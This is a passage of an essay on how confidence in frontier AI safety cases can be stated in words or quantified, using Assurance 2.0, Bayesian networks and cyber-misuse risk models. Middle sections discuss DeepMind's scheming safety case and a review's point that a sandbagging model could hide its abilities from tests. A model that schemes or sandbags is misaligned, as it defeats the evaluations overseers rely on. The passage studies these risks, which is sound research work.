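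Habli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind has described one such capability as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause this kind of harm on its own, because the harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the resources to act on the model's output. A capability score therefore covers only one of the conditions for harm, and the rest of the safety case has to address the others.

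Context is hardest to supply for the general-purpose models at issue here. An aircraft engine has a known use, whereas millions of people use a chatbot for purposes its developer never considered. The York group recognises this difficulty in *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025), writing that general-purpose AI is so complex to develop that it can exceed the "context-specific bounds" of established methods, even where engineers use it for something as specific as a clinical assistant.

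Feakins and colleagues do not reject numbers. They define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and they list confidence assessment among the characteristic features of a safety case. The notation they use has a symbol for attaching a statement of confidence to a claim. They describe qualitative argument as an accepted method among both safety engineers and AI researchers, and mention that other writers on frontier AI see a use for quantitative assessment. They also cite with approval a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that deliberative alignment cut a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But they expect many quantitative methods from the older industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

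### What a verdict in words leaves out

Two reviewers can both sign a statement that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, even if one would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year and the other only one in a million. The word "unacceptable" hides their disagreement, and they may never discover it. Feakins and colleagues encounter a similar problem when they ask at what point a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazardous event. The threshold could be billions of dollars in damage or a certain number of foreseeable deaths, and they ask who should decide.

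Their answer is to make the decision traceable, with affected groups agreeing on how much residual risk to tolerate and a risk owner who has to answer for accepting it. This identifies who is responsible for the judgement, but it works less well for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases the difficulty. But if the harm counts as infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its probability, so the owner would never be allowed to stop reducing the risk. To apply ALARP at all, someone has to treat the harm as finite and estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is.

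Verbal judgements in the older industries also rest on numbers. Barrett and colleagues explain that engineers can support a claim about probability by showing that they followed a standard, because the standard defines the probabilities that go with each level of rigour. Carmakers and aircraft software developers have standards that set how much work is enough for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has none, so its developers decide for themselves how much is enough. Feakins and colleagues would like an AI equivalent of safety integrity levels, which set a target for risk reduction according to how serious the risk is. That would make verbal judgements more precise, but whoever wrote the standard would have to do the quantitative work that Goemans and colleagues thought infeasible.

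Reviewers also need to know how much doubt is left. Barrett and colleagues note that hardly any practical safety case can establish its top-level claim beyond question, so a flat statement that the system is safe leaves readers unsure how confident to be. A figure could also help a developer see which doubts matter most. Someone who prefers words can answer that a list of open defeaters is more informative than a percentage. In the example with 21 hazards, a reviewer could see from the list that the evidence on one hazard had turned out badly, and would investigate, but could not see this from the figure of 0.765. This is a convincing reason to publish the list, but a less convincing reason to publish nothing else, because readers can't tell from a list of twenty small doubts how much doubt there is overall.

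A further objection is that anyone who decides to deploy has already accepted a probability. In slides on assurance, the British cybersecurity company NCC Group (2024) describes the purpose of an assurance case as supporting the decision to deploy or not, and the outcome of an evaluation as a degree of belief in the top-level claim. A little decision theory shows what the decision commits people to. Let B be the benefit of deploying a system that is in fact safe, L the loss if the safety claim is false, and p the probability that it is false. Deploying beats not deploying, on average, only if (1 − p)B > pL, which means

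p < B / (B + L).

If the loss from wrongly deploying a system would be 999 times the benefit of rightly deploying it, a board that deploys is acting as though the chance of being wrong is below one in a thousand, whether or not it states a probability.

The algebra is sound, but it yields an upper limit, not an estimate, and the limit depends on values for B and L that people dispute as much as p. It also shows what the board would have to believe to be consistent, but gives no reason to think the belief is true. Graydon and Holloway add that a number is not enough to reach a decision. Few of the papers they reviewed explain how to get from a confidence figure to a verdict, so a reader who learns that confidence is 80% cannot tell whether that is far too little or more than enough. NCC Group's slides present the calculations as a way to explore trade-offs, and the evaluator gives the verdict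 in words, judging the system to be, for example, adequately safe or unsafe. Still, a board that wrote down its implied limit would give outsiders something definite to challenge.

The most awkward objection is that arguments made without probabilities need proof too. If people should not rely on an unvalidated formula, it is unclear why they should rely on an unvalidated panel of experts. Habli and colleagues concede, as Buhl and colleagues did, that the evidence for safety cases is thin. They also cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, after which an official review warned that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety.

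Graydon and Holloway reply that a number may impress people more than a verbal judgement, even when they know equally little about the reliability of either, and that they may then stop looking for problems. This is plausible, though they offer it as a possibility and not as an experimental finding. The student experiment they reviewed suggests how unsteady verbal ratings can be. When students rated the same conclusion twice from the same premises, their ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a step on a five-step scale. The method's output differed from the students' ratings by about as much.

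Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test whether a confidence method can be trusted. Different analysts should get similar results from the same argument. Different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system should also produce similar results. Over the years, systems that received high confidence should have fewer accidents. Researchers could test panels of reviewers in the same way. For frontier AI, they could start the first two tests now, but the third needs a long record of safety cases and accidents, which does not yet exist.

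## The case for putting a probability on the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suspect that earlier formulas for confidence gave absurd answers because analysts used the same calculation to decide whether an argument was sound and how strongly to believe it. Probability is poorly suited to judging soundness. In their own method, Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first and put a probability only on arguments they find sound. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the cyber template in 2025.

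Catastrophic failures of aircraft software have to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it survives another n hours is only about 50%. But if reviewers were already 95% confident that the software contained no critical faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 10n more hours without a critical failure. That prior confidence comes largely from the assurance argument, so engineers need to put a probability on that argument.

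Numbers can also prevent misunderstandings, although they can mislead too. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recall that decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also recall that before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low.

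### Soundness first, numbers last

Reviewers begin with the logic and the weight of the evidence. The standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

They then look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues want this done by people whose explicit goal is to find flaws, first inside the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. They compare the arrangement to a court, where the biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch.

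Some doubts will remain, and the developer has to show that the risk they pose is negligible or manageable. The developer has to resolve any doubt that is significant by itself, but minor ones can remain if there are few enough. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten code-checking warnings that people had to settle by hand might be acceptable, but not a hundred. Reviewers assign probabilities only after the developer has dealt with these doubts.

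This order deals with the worst of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, such as one in which doubt about a list of hazards barely changed the result. Under Assurance 2.0, an analyst who was almost certain that the list had gaps would reject the argument before calculating anything. If confidence in the list is 85%, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by that figure and get 76.5%, compared with 89.5% under the older method.

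The protection is weaker in less extreme cases. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the list is complete has no general threshold for deciding whether that counts as "true". Bloomfield and Rushby also answer their critics only with reworked examples, which show that the method handles the known counterexamples but not how it performs in ordinary use.

In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the absolute values of the probabilities "carry little significance". They want to use the probabilities to compare two arguments about the same system, to find the weak parts of one argument, and to decide how much checking a less critical system can do without. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems. Barrett's team thought in early 2025 that cyber misuse still counted as less critical, but the hacking results of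 2026 make that hard to maintain.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

A reviewer might be 90% confident in a claim after reading the evidence because she was 85% confident before she opened the file. To find out what the evidence contributed, Barrett and colleagues use two measures of the change, named after John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Ellery Eells:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

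Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

Here P(C) is confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is confidence afterwards. With logarithms to base 10, two reviewers who both end at 90% can get very different results:

| Reviewer | Before | After | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral at the start | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Already confident | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

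Bloomfield and Rushby consider even 0.26 "rather lukewarm" and would question the expert further. One way to do this is to ask for the same quantity in another form. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio inside the Keynes measure equals P(E | C) / P(E), so the expert can estimate the probability of the evidence instead of the probability of the claim. If the two answers disagree, the expert's judgements are inconsistent and need to be reviewed.

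The same reasoning shows what kind of second evidence to look for. There are two ways to write the probability that the claim and both pieces of evidence are true:

P(C | E₁ ∧ E₂) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) × P(C | E₁) × P(E₁)

Cancelling P(E₁) and rearranging gives

P(C | E₁ ∧ E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence in the claim. It is large when that evidence is unlikely given the first piece alone, but much more likely if the claim is also true.

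Suppose a successful shutdown drill has left a reviewer 80% confident in the claim that a company would withdraw a dangerous model. She gives a second drill of the same kind a 95% chance of success overall and a 98% chance if the claim is true. If it succeeds, her confidence rises by a factor of 0.98/0.95, to about 83%. Suppose that instead of seeing a second drill, she learns that the company once withdrew a profitable product over a safety concern. She would have given that a 50% chance overall and a 60% chance if the claim is true, so her confidence rises from 80% by a factor of 0.6/0.5, to 96%.

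For AI evaluations, this means that a tenth hacking benchmark adds little if it resembles the nine that the model has already failed. The model is likely to fail again whether it lacks the skill or has a skill that all the tests miss. Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to attack monitoring, where criminals' chat groups and threat reports shared between companies are most useful together if each reveals attacks that the other misses. They note that experts must supply all the probabilities, and Assurance 2.0 contains no procedure for obtaining them. They tried using language models as the expert panel.

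### Two rules for combining confidence

Once every leaf claim and side-claim has a probability, reviewers can calculate confidence in the claims above them. If a claim C follows deductively from subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W, confidence in C should be at least P(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ). The 2024 method has two ways to calculate this probability.

The product rule assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of another. Then

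P(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the probabilities of an argument's parts can be multiplied even if the parts are not independent. In their view, reviewers assess each part of a sound argument on the assumption that the rest is true, so the probabilities they give are already conditional on one another and can correctly be multiplied. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some people will find this approach too aggressive.

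The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. The combination fails if at least one part fails, and the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Therefore

P(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)].

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower bound is zero. The bound holds however the parts are related, and it is exact when no two of them can fail together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this rule also assumes independence.

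Barrett's team applied both rules to their seven-day shutdown claim, using invented probabilities:

| Part of the argument | Confidence given the evidence | Side-claim | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| The developer revises the safety case in time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
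| There is no delay between these activities | | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| **Whole claim** | | | **0.17** | **1.5** |

Multiplying the seven probabilities gives about 17%. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the rule that adds them gives no guarantee. Yet each probability is at least 0.6, and most would sound respectable in a report.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how probable each of the seven parts would have to be to give 95% confidence in this one claim. If all seven have the same probability p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum-of-doubts rule requires 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p is 99.29%. They doubt that anyone could reach such figures for claims about how executives will behave in an emergency.

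A complete safety case may have a hundred parts, and both rules would then require about 99.95% confidence in each. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) found an average of 110 evidence nodes in six published assurance cases. Even if reviewers were 99% confident in each of a hundred parts, the product would be 37% and the sum-of-doubts bound would be zero.

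### Why the figure comes out so low

The 17% is the probability that all seven parts of the argument hold. The claim could still be true if some of them failed. For instance, detection might take two days instead of one while the revision takes three instead of five, and the model would still be offline within the week. Barrett and colleagues treat the parts as necessary as well as sufficient, which makes the claim look less likely than it is. A low product means the argument gives the claim little support, so it would be a mistake to tell a board that the claim is 83% likely to be false.

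The parts are also unlikely to be independent. Barrett's team point out that one budget and one group of people may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so how well a company is run would probably affect all three. If the seven parts succeed and fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the probability that all of them hold is 0.6, the lowest figure in the table. Depending on how the parts are related, the same figures are compatible with an overall probability anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

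Every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the result, so a developer who states an assumption scores worse than one who leaves it out. Deleting the side-claim about delays would raise the figure from 17% to 22%, even though it would make the argument invalid. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed that removing any branch raises the figure, and that the shape of the argument makes no difference under either rule.

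They replied that a developer who removes a branch must repair the argument above it, and reviewers would then have less confidence in what was left. Reviewers may also raise a figure by hand to credit small, well-justified steps. That is reasonable, but the correction then depends entirely on their judgement. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and suggest at least requiring a written justification.

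### Separate lines of argument for one claim

In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper saying that they no longer recommended either rule for general use. Their December report replaces them with several rules, and the choice depends on why a claim has more than one subclaim. The report applies the rules to the same three confidence figures, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Result |
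|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows, so assume the worst | 1 minus the sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All are needed and each builds on the last | Product of conditional figures (0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| They cover separate circumstances, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest figure | 0.90 |
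| They are independent lines of argument for the same claim | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, depending almost entirely on how the analyst classifies the step. Reviewers would therefore have to check the classification at least as closely as the figures.

The last row is the strongest reply to the complaint that thorough arguments score badly. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, so adding the second argument raises the combined confidence to 99.5%. In Assurance 2.0, both subclaims still have to pass the soundness check, so a developer cannot use a good argument to make up for a bad one.

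The combined confidence depends on whether the lines are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby show that two lines with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they cover the same concerns, to 98%, if they cover entirely different ones. The side-claim has to establish that the lines differ enough. With 90% confidence in that side-claim, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. This is too low if the side-claim concerns only independence, because the testing would still count if the lines overlapped. Giving 90% weight to the combined 99.5% and 10% to the 95% from testing alone yields about 99%.

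Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. If reviewers were 80% confident that it lacked the first and 70% confident that it lacked the second, and treated the two as independent, they would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94% confident that it lacked at least one.

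But a sandbagging model would hide both abilities at once. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objected that DeepMind had not ruled this out, and that the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested. If there is a 10% chance that the model is hiding its abilities, roughly that much doubt remains no matter how many of these tests it fails. Expert opinion is not automatically independent of benchmarks either, since experts who have read the scores will partly repeat them.

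A more basic problem is that the weighted average is wrong for a claim that requires every subclaim to be true, such as the cyber template's claim that a model gives no uplift in any realistic setting. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the average where subclaims cover separate hazards, components or operating conditions. In their example, three sets of circumstances carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives an average of 90.5%. That figure is correct if exactly one set of circumstances will arise and the claim is that the system will cope with it. But the probability that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the least certain one.

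For the seven-day claim, the new report goes back to multiplying the three confidence figures. Each activity starts where the previous one ends, so Bloomfield and Rushby read the figures as already conditional and call the product exact. They get 21.8% because they leave out the side-claim about delays, and including it brings the figure back to 17%. Better theory has therefore not raised the result. It is low because parts of the argument are weak, and only better evidence or a better argument would improve it.

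### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A Bayesian network can directly represent an argument whose parts affect each other in complicated ways. An analyst draws each uncertain factor as a node, with an arrow from one node to another if the first affects the probability of the second. Each node without incoming arrows needs a starting probability. Every other node needs a table with a probability for each combination of values of the nodes it depends on, so a node that depends on ten yes-or-no nodes needs 1,024 entries.

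Suppose two claims about a security team each have an 80% probability of being true, and both depend on whether the team has enough money. If it does, which is 75% likely, each claim is 95% likely to be true; otherwise, each is 35% likely. The probability that both are true is 0.75 × 0.95² + 0.25 × 0.35², or about 71%. The product rule gives 64% because it treats the claims as independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these networks for individual steps with complex dependencies. They oppose software that automatically converts a whole argument into a network, because the argument tree does not contain the dependencies and a person has to think of them. They built one network about software testing with figures "plucked from the air", but it still helped them see that the weak point was the test oracle, the reference used to judge whether a test has been passed.

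Dempster–Shafer theory lets an expert leave part of a judgement uncommitted. After reading the log of a shutdown drill, she might assign 0.6 to "the company would withdraw the model", 0.1 to "it would not" and 0.3 to "can't tell". Her belief in the claim that the company would withdraw the model is 0.6. The claim's plausibility is 0.9, which is 1 minus her belief that it is false. Suppose a second, independent source assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to the same three options. Dempster's rule multiplies each of her assignments by each of the second source's, discards the products of contradictory pairs, which total 0.17 here, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Belief in the claim rises to 0.76, and the uncommitted part falls to 0.11.

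The advantage is that the result distinguishes an expert who thinks the chances are even from one who has no idea. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the theory is plausible for weighing evidence, but think it represents logical reasoning badly. They also point out that researchers have proposed many rival rules for combining judgements, which suggests the details are unsettled. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a related approach to update confidence in machine-learning components during operation.

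Diemert and Weber estimated how much work one version of each method would take for an argument with about 350 nodes:

| | Bayesian network | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|
| Input for each piece of evidence | One probability | A verdict, and confidence in that verdict |
| Settings for each step with n subclaims | n + 2 | 2n + 3 |
| Decisions in the worst case | 971 | 1,716 |
| Estimated effort in the average case | 14 hours | 26 hours |

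In this version of the Bayesian method, the analyst gives each subclaim one weight instead of filling in large tables. She also decides whether the subclaims are all needed or are alternatives, and assigns a number to any doubt they leave unexplained.

The estimates in hours are based on assumptions rather than on timing real analysts. Diemert and Weber allow five minutes for each piece of evidence and half a minute for each decision about the argument, and assume that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps in five. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone signed a document, but not to judge whether a set of hacking tasks resembles what criminals do, so the true figure for a frontier AI safety case is likely to be much higher.

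### Deciding which doubt to tackle first

Even if nobody trusts the overall probability, calculating it may show where more work would help. Barrett and colleagues compare two defeaters in the seven-day argument. One is that past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks, which casts doubt on the monitoring. The other is that a company under commercial pressure may ignore its own shutdown protocol.

They suppose that refuting the first would raise confidence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and so confidence in the whole claim from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the second would raise confidence in the shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9, and in the whole claim only to 0.20. Under the product rule, the gain depends on the ratio by which confidence in a part improves, not on the part's position in the tree.

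This effect is only one input to their ranking. Defeaters that threaten the logic come first, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. For the rest they calculate a score:

(probability that the defeater is right + effect on confidence) / effort to investigate it.

A team can give each term its own weight. With equal weights, the first defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the second (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate the monitoring first.

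The effect on confidence hardly influences these scores. Without it, the scores are 1.25 and 0.81, and the order is the same. Barrett's team note that the effects are about a tenth the size of the probabilities and advise testing other weights. The comparison also depends on which figure a defeater changes. The team describe the doubt about commercial pressure as an attack on the side-claim that the drill was realistic, but their calculation changes the confidence in the shutdown claim. If refuting the doubt raised confidence in the side-claim from 0.7 to 1, confidence in the whole claim would reach 0.25, the same figure as for the other defeater.

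The ranking also conflicts with the rest of the method. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater is unsupported, and Barrett and colleagues say that any probability attached to it is meaningless. But a team needs the ranking while defeaters are open. It can still use the figures as a rough guide to priorities, provided nobody reports them as confidence in the safety case.

### An attempt on a published safety case

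The review of DeepMind's scheming case is the fullest trial of Assurance 2.0 on a real AI model. Six reviewers, including Robin Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

The check on soundness was the most productive. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that an AI model would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. Assigning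 a probability to the stealth tests would not have exposed this flaw in the argument.

The team found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show great stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The results on situational awareness followed the same pattern. The reviewers gave these verdicts in words because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who weighed the evidence valued the discipline of the exercise but found the outputs "not directly useful".

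They never reached a figure for overall confidence, because too many defeaters were still open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that its own example, a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, was also too immature for a confidence assessment. Of these three applications of Assurance 2.0 to AI, only the seven-day example has produced a probability, and its inputs were invented.

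## The case for estimating the risk itself

A board can be 95% confident in a safety case and still not know how much harm to expect from the model. Some researchers therefore want the safety case to include an estimate of that harm. A developer might claim, for example, that releasing a model adds less than $50 million a year to expected losses from cybercrime. The evidence would come from a risk model, which breaks a route to harm into steps and gives each a quantity or a probability. Goemans and colleagues also used the term "risk model", but only to mean a combination of an attacker, a type of attack and a target.

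In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), who work with the research organisation SaferAI, give a detailed method for estimating risk. They point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do, but a capability is only a source of risk. A company that adds safeguards when a model crosses such a limit cannot tell how far they reduce the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. They also think numerical predictions are easier to learn from. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and none occurs, analysts know they have to review the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

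Risk models are organised around the sequence of events in an attack and safety cases around the steps of an argument, so neither replaces the other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests using the results of risk models as evidence in safety cases.

### Six steps from an attack to an estimate

Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of these yield 560 combinations in the cyber domain. Murray and colleagues keep the combinations that are plausible and consistent with history, and in which they expect AI to make a difference. They drop, for example, attacks by hobbyists on well-guarded defence targets.

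They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. The probability of success is the most complicated part, so they divide it into the steps an attacker has to complete. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but an attack can be divided too finely. A list of specific ways to break into a network will miss some, whereas an expert who judges whether a state could break in can draw on everything she knows.

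Dividing an attack into steps can also make it look less likely than it is, much as extra claims lowered the calculated confidence in Assurance 2.0. The error is more worrying here because it understates the danger. Murray's team try to avoid it by leaving out steps that help an attacker but are not essential, and steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. Analysts use incident reports, past frequencies and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasoning for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and planted errors, and the other nine figures could still be wrong.

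For each quantity that AI might change, analysts next choose a benchmark as an indicator. The benchmark must be relevant to the step, accepted by researchers as a sound measure, and hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum. The cyber risk models use Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Analysts also rank the tasks by difficulty.

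Experts have to convert benchmark scores into the probability of a successful attack, because no formula does. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate how likely an attacker with full access to a model would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could solve. A model can solve a task, by this definition, if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, in a variant of the Delphi method. Analysts can interpolate between the answers to apply the same mapping to later AI models.

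Finally, a Bayesian network combines the quantities. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps an attacker must complete. If the attacker can try every available route and needs only one to work, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that every route fails.

A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution that shows the average harm and the chance that harm exceeds $1 billion. Each repetition uses values from only one expert, which preserves some of the correlation between estimates, since an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the rest.

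### One scenario worked through

In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a criminal group that attacks a large American company. The group gains access through targeted phishing emails, installs malware, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. The scenario has six parts, and multiplying them gives the expected harm in a year:

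H = N × A × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × D

Here N is the number of groups, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage from one successful attack. The probability of gaining access is p₁, the probability of then developing and deploying malware successfully is p₂, and the probability of then achieving the group's aims is p₃. Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so analysts can multiply them.

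The team estimated only p₂. Forecasters had put it at 25% without AI. Experts at a workshop thought it would rise to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve even the hardest Cybench tasks. To illustrate the effect on the total, suppose, using invented values for the other figures, that 20 groups make 10 attempts each, p₁ is 30%, p₃ is 40%, and a successful attack costs $10 million.

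| Probability of the malware step | Successful attacks a year | Expected yearly harm | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no AI) | 6.0 | $60 million | 1.0 |
| 30% | 7.2 | $72 million | 1.2 |
| 35% | 8.4 | $84 million | 1.4 |
| 40% | 9.6 | $96 million | 1.6 |
| 65% | 15.6 | $156 million | 2.6 |

The multiples in the last column do not depend on the invented figures, because everything except p₂ cancels out. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so this step alone could at most quadruple the harm, but the numbers of attackers and attempts have no such limit.

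A model that helps with malware probably also helps with phishing emails and with finding valuable data. If all six parts rose by 20%, expected harm would rise by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about 3. If they all rose by 40%, the factor would be about 7.5. An analyst who measured only the malware step would report a factor of 1.2 or 1.4.

Errors in the estimates compound too. Suppose each of the six parts is equally likely to be half its best estimate or one and a half times it. Expected harm stays at $60 million if the errors are independent, but rises to about $342 million, 5.7 times as much, if they all go in the same direction. It rises because six high values together add far more harm than six low values remove. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. They also note that the number of possible connections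 grows quickly, from 10 pairs in a model with five quantities to 45 in a model with ten.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

The same research group then applied the full method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to states spying on governments. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated yearly losses in dollars at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a model that can solve every task on both benchmarks.

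In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it, and the largest proportional rise was in amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still for a model that had mastered the benchmarks. The size of the increase depends heavily on who estimates it. Human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, while language models playing the part of experts covered all nine. In the scenario they shared, the humans estimated much larger increases at both levels of AI capability, with differences of more than tenfold. The study is therefore better evidence that AI raises the risk than of how much it raises it.

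Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the way the simulated experts described their uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team use a distribution whose average is

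(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

With a best guess of 3 and limits of 1 and 20, the average is 5.5. The simulated experts often replaced a lopsided range like this with a narrow, symmetric one. With limits of 2 and 4, the average is 3, so the estimated risk falls even though the best guess is the same.

The team calculated how much of each increase came from the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each factor's share is its logarithm as a proportion of the total. If the number of attackers doubled and the chance of success rose by 40%, the shares would be 67% and 33%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest. Within an attack, AI tended to help most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage,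 although this varied a great deal.

A test of skill, such as the one at the bottom of the cyber template, would miss any increase in risk that comes from more people attacking. In the two ransomware scenarios, for example, the number of groups attacking small companies rose with AI capability, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed.

The uncertainty grew with capability in almost every scenario. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their combined estimate of total risk was so skewed that at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the average. Murray's team recommend using the estimates for comparisons, such as deciding which step to defend first, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

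The results for "current" AI are also out of date. The team matched that level to a model that solved 55% of Cybench, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top score at about 93%. For the quantities tied to Cybench, the estimates for a model that has mastered the benchmark are now closer to reality.

### Estimating the effect of safeguards

Murray's models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities. A developer whose model is dangerous without safeguards also needs to know how much harm remains once safeguards are in place. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "uplift model" that estimates this in terms of time. It covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

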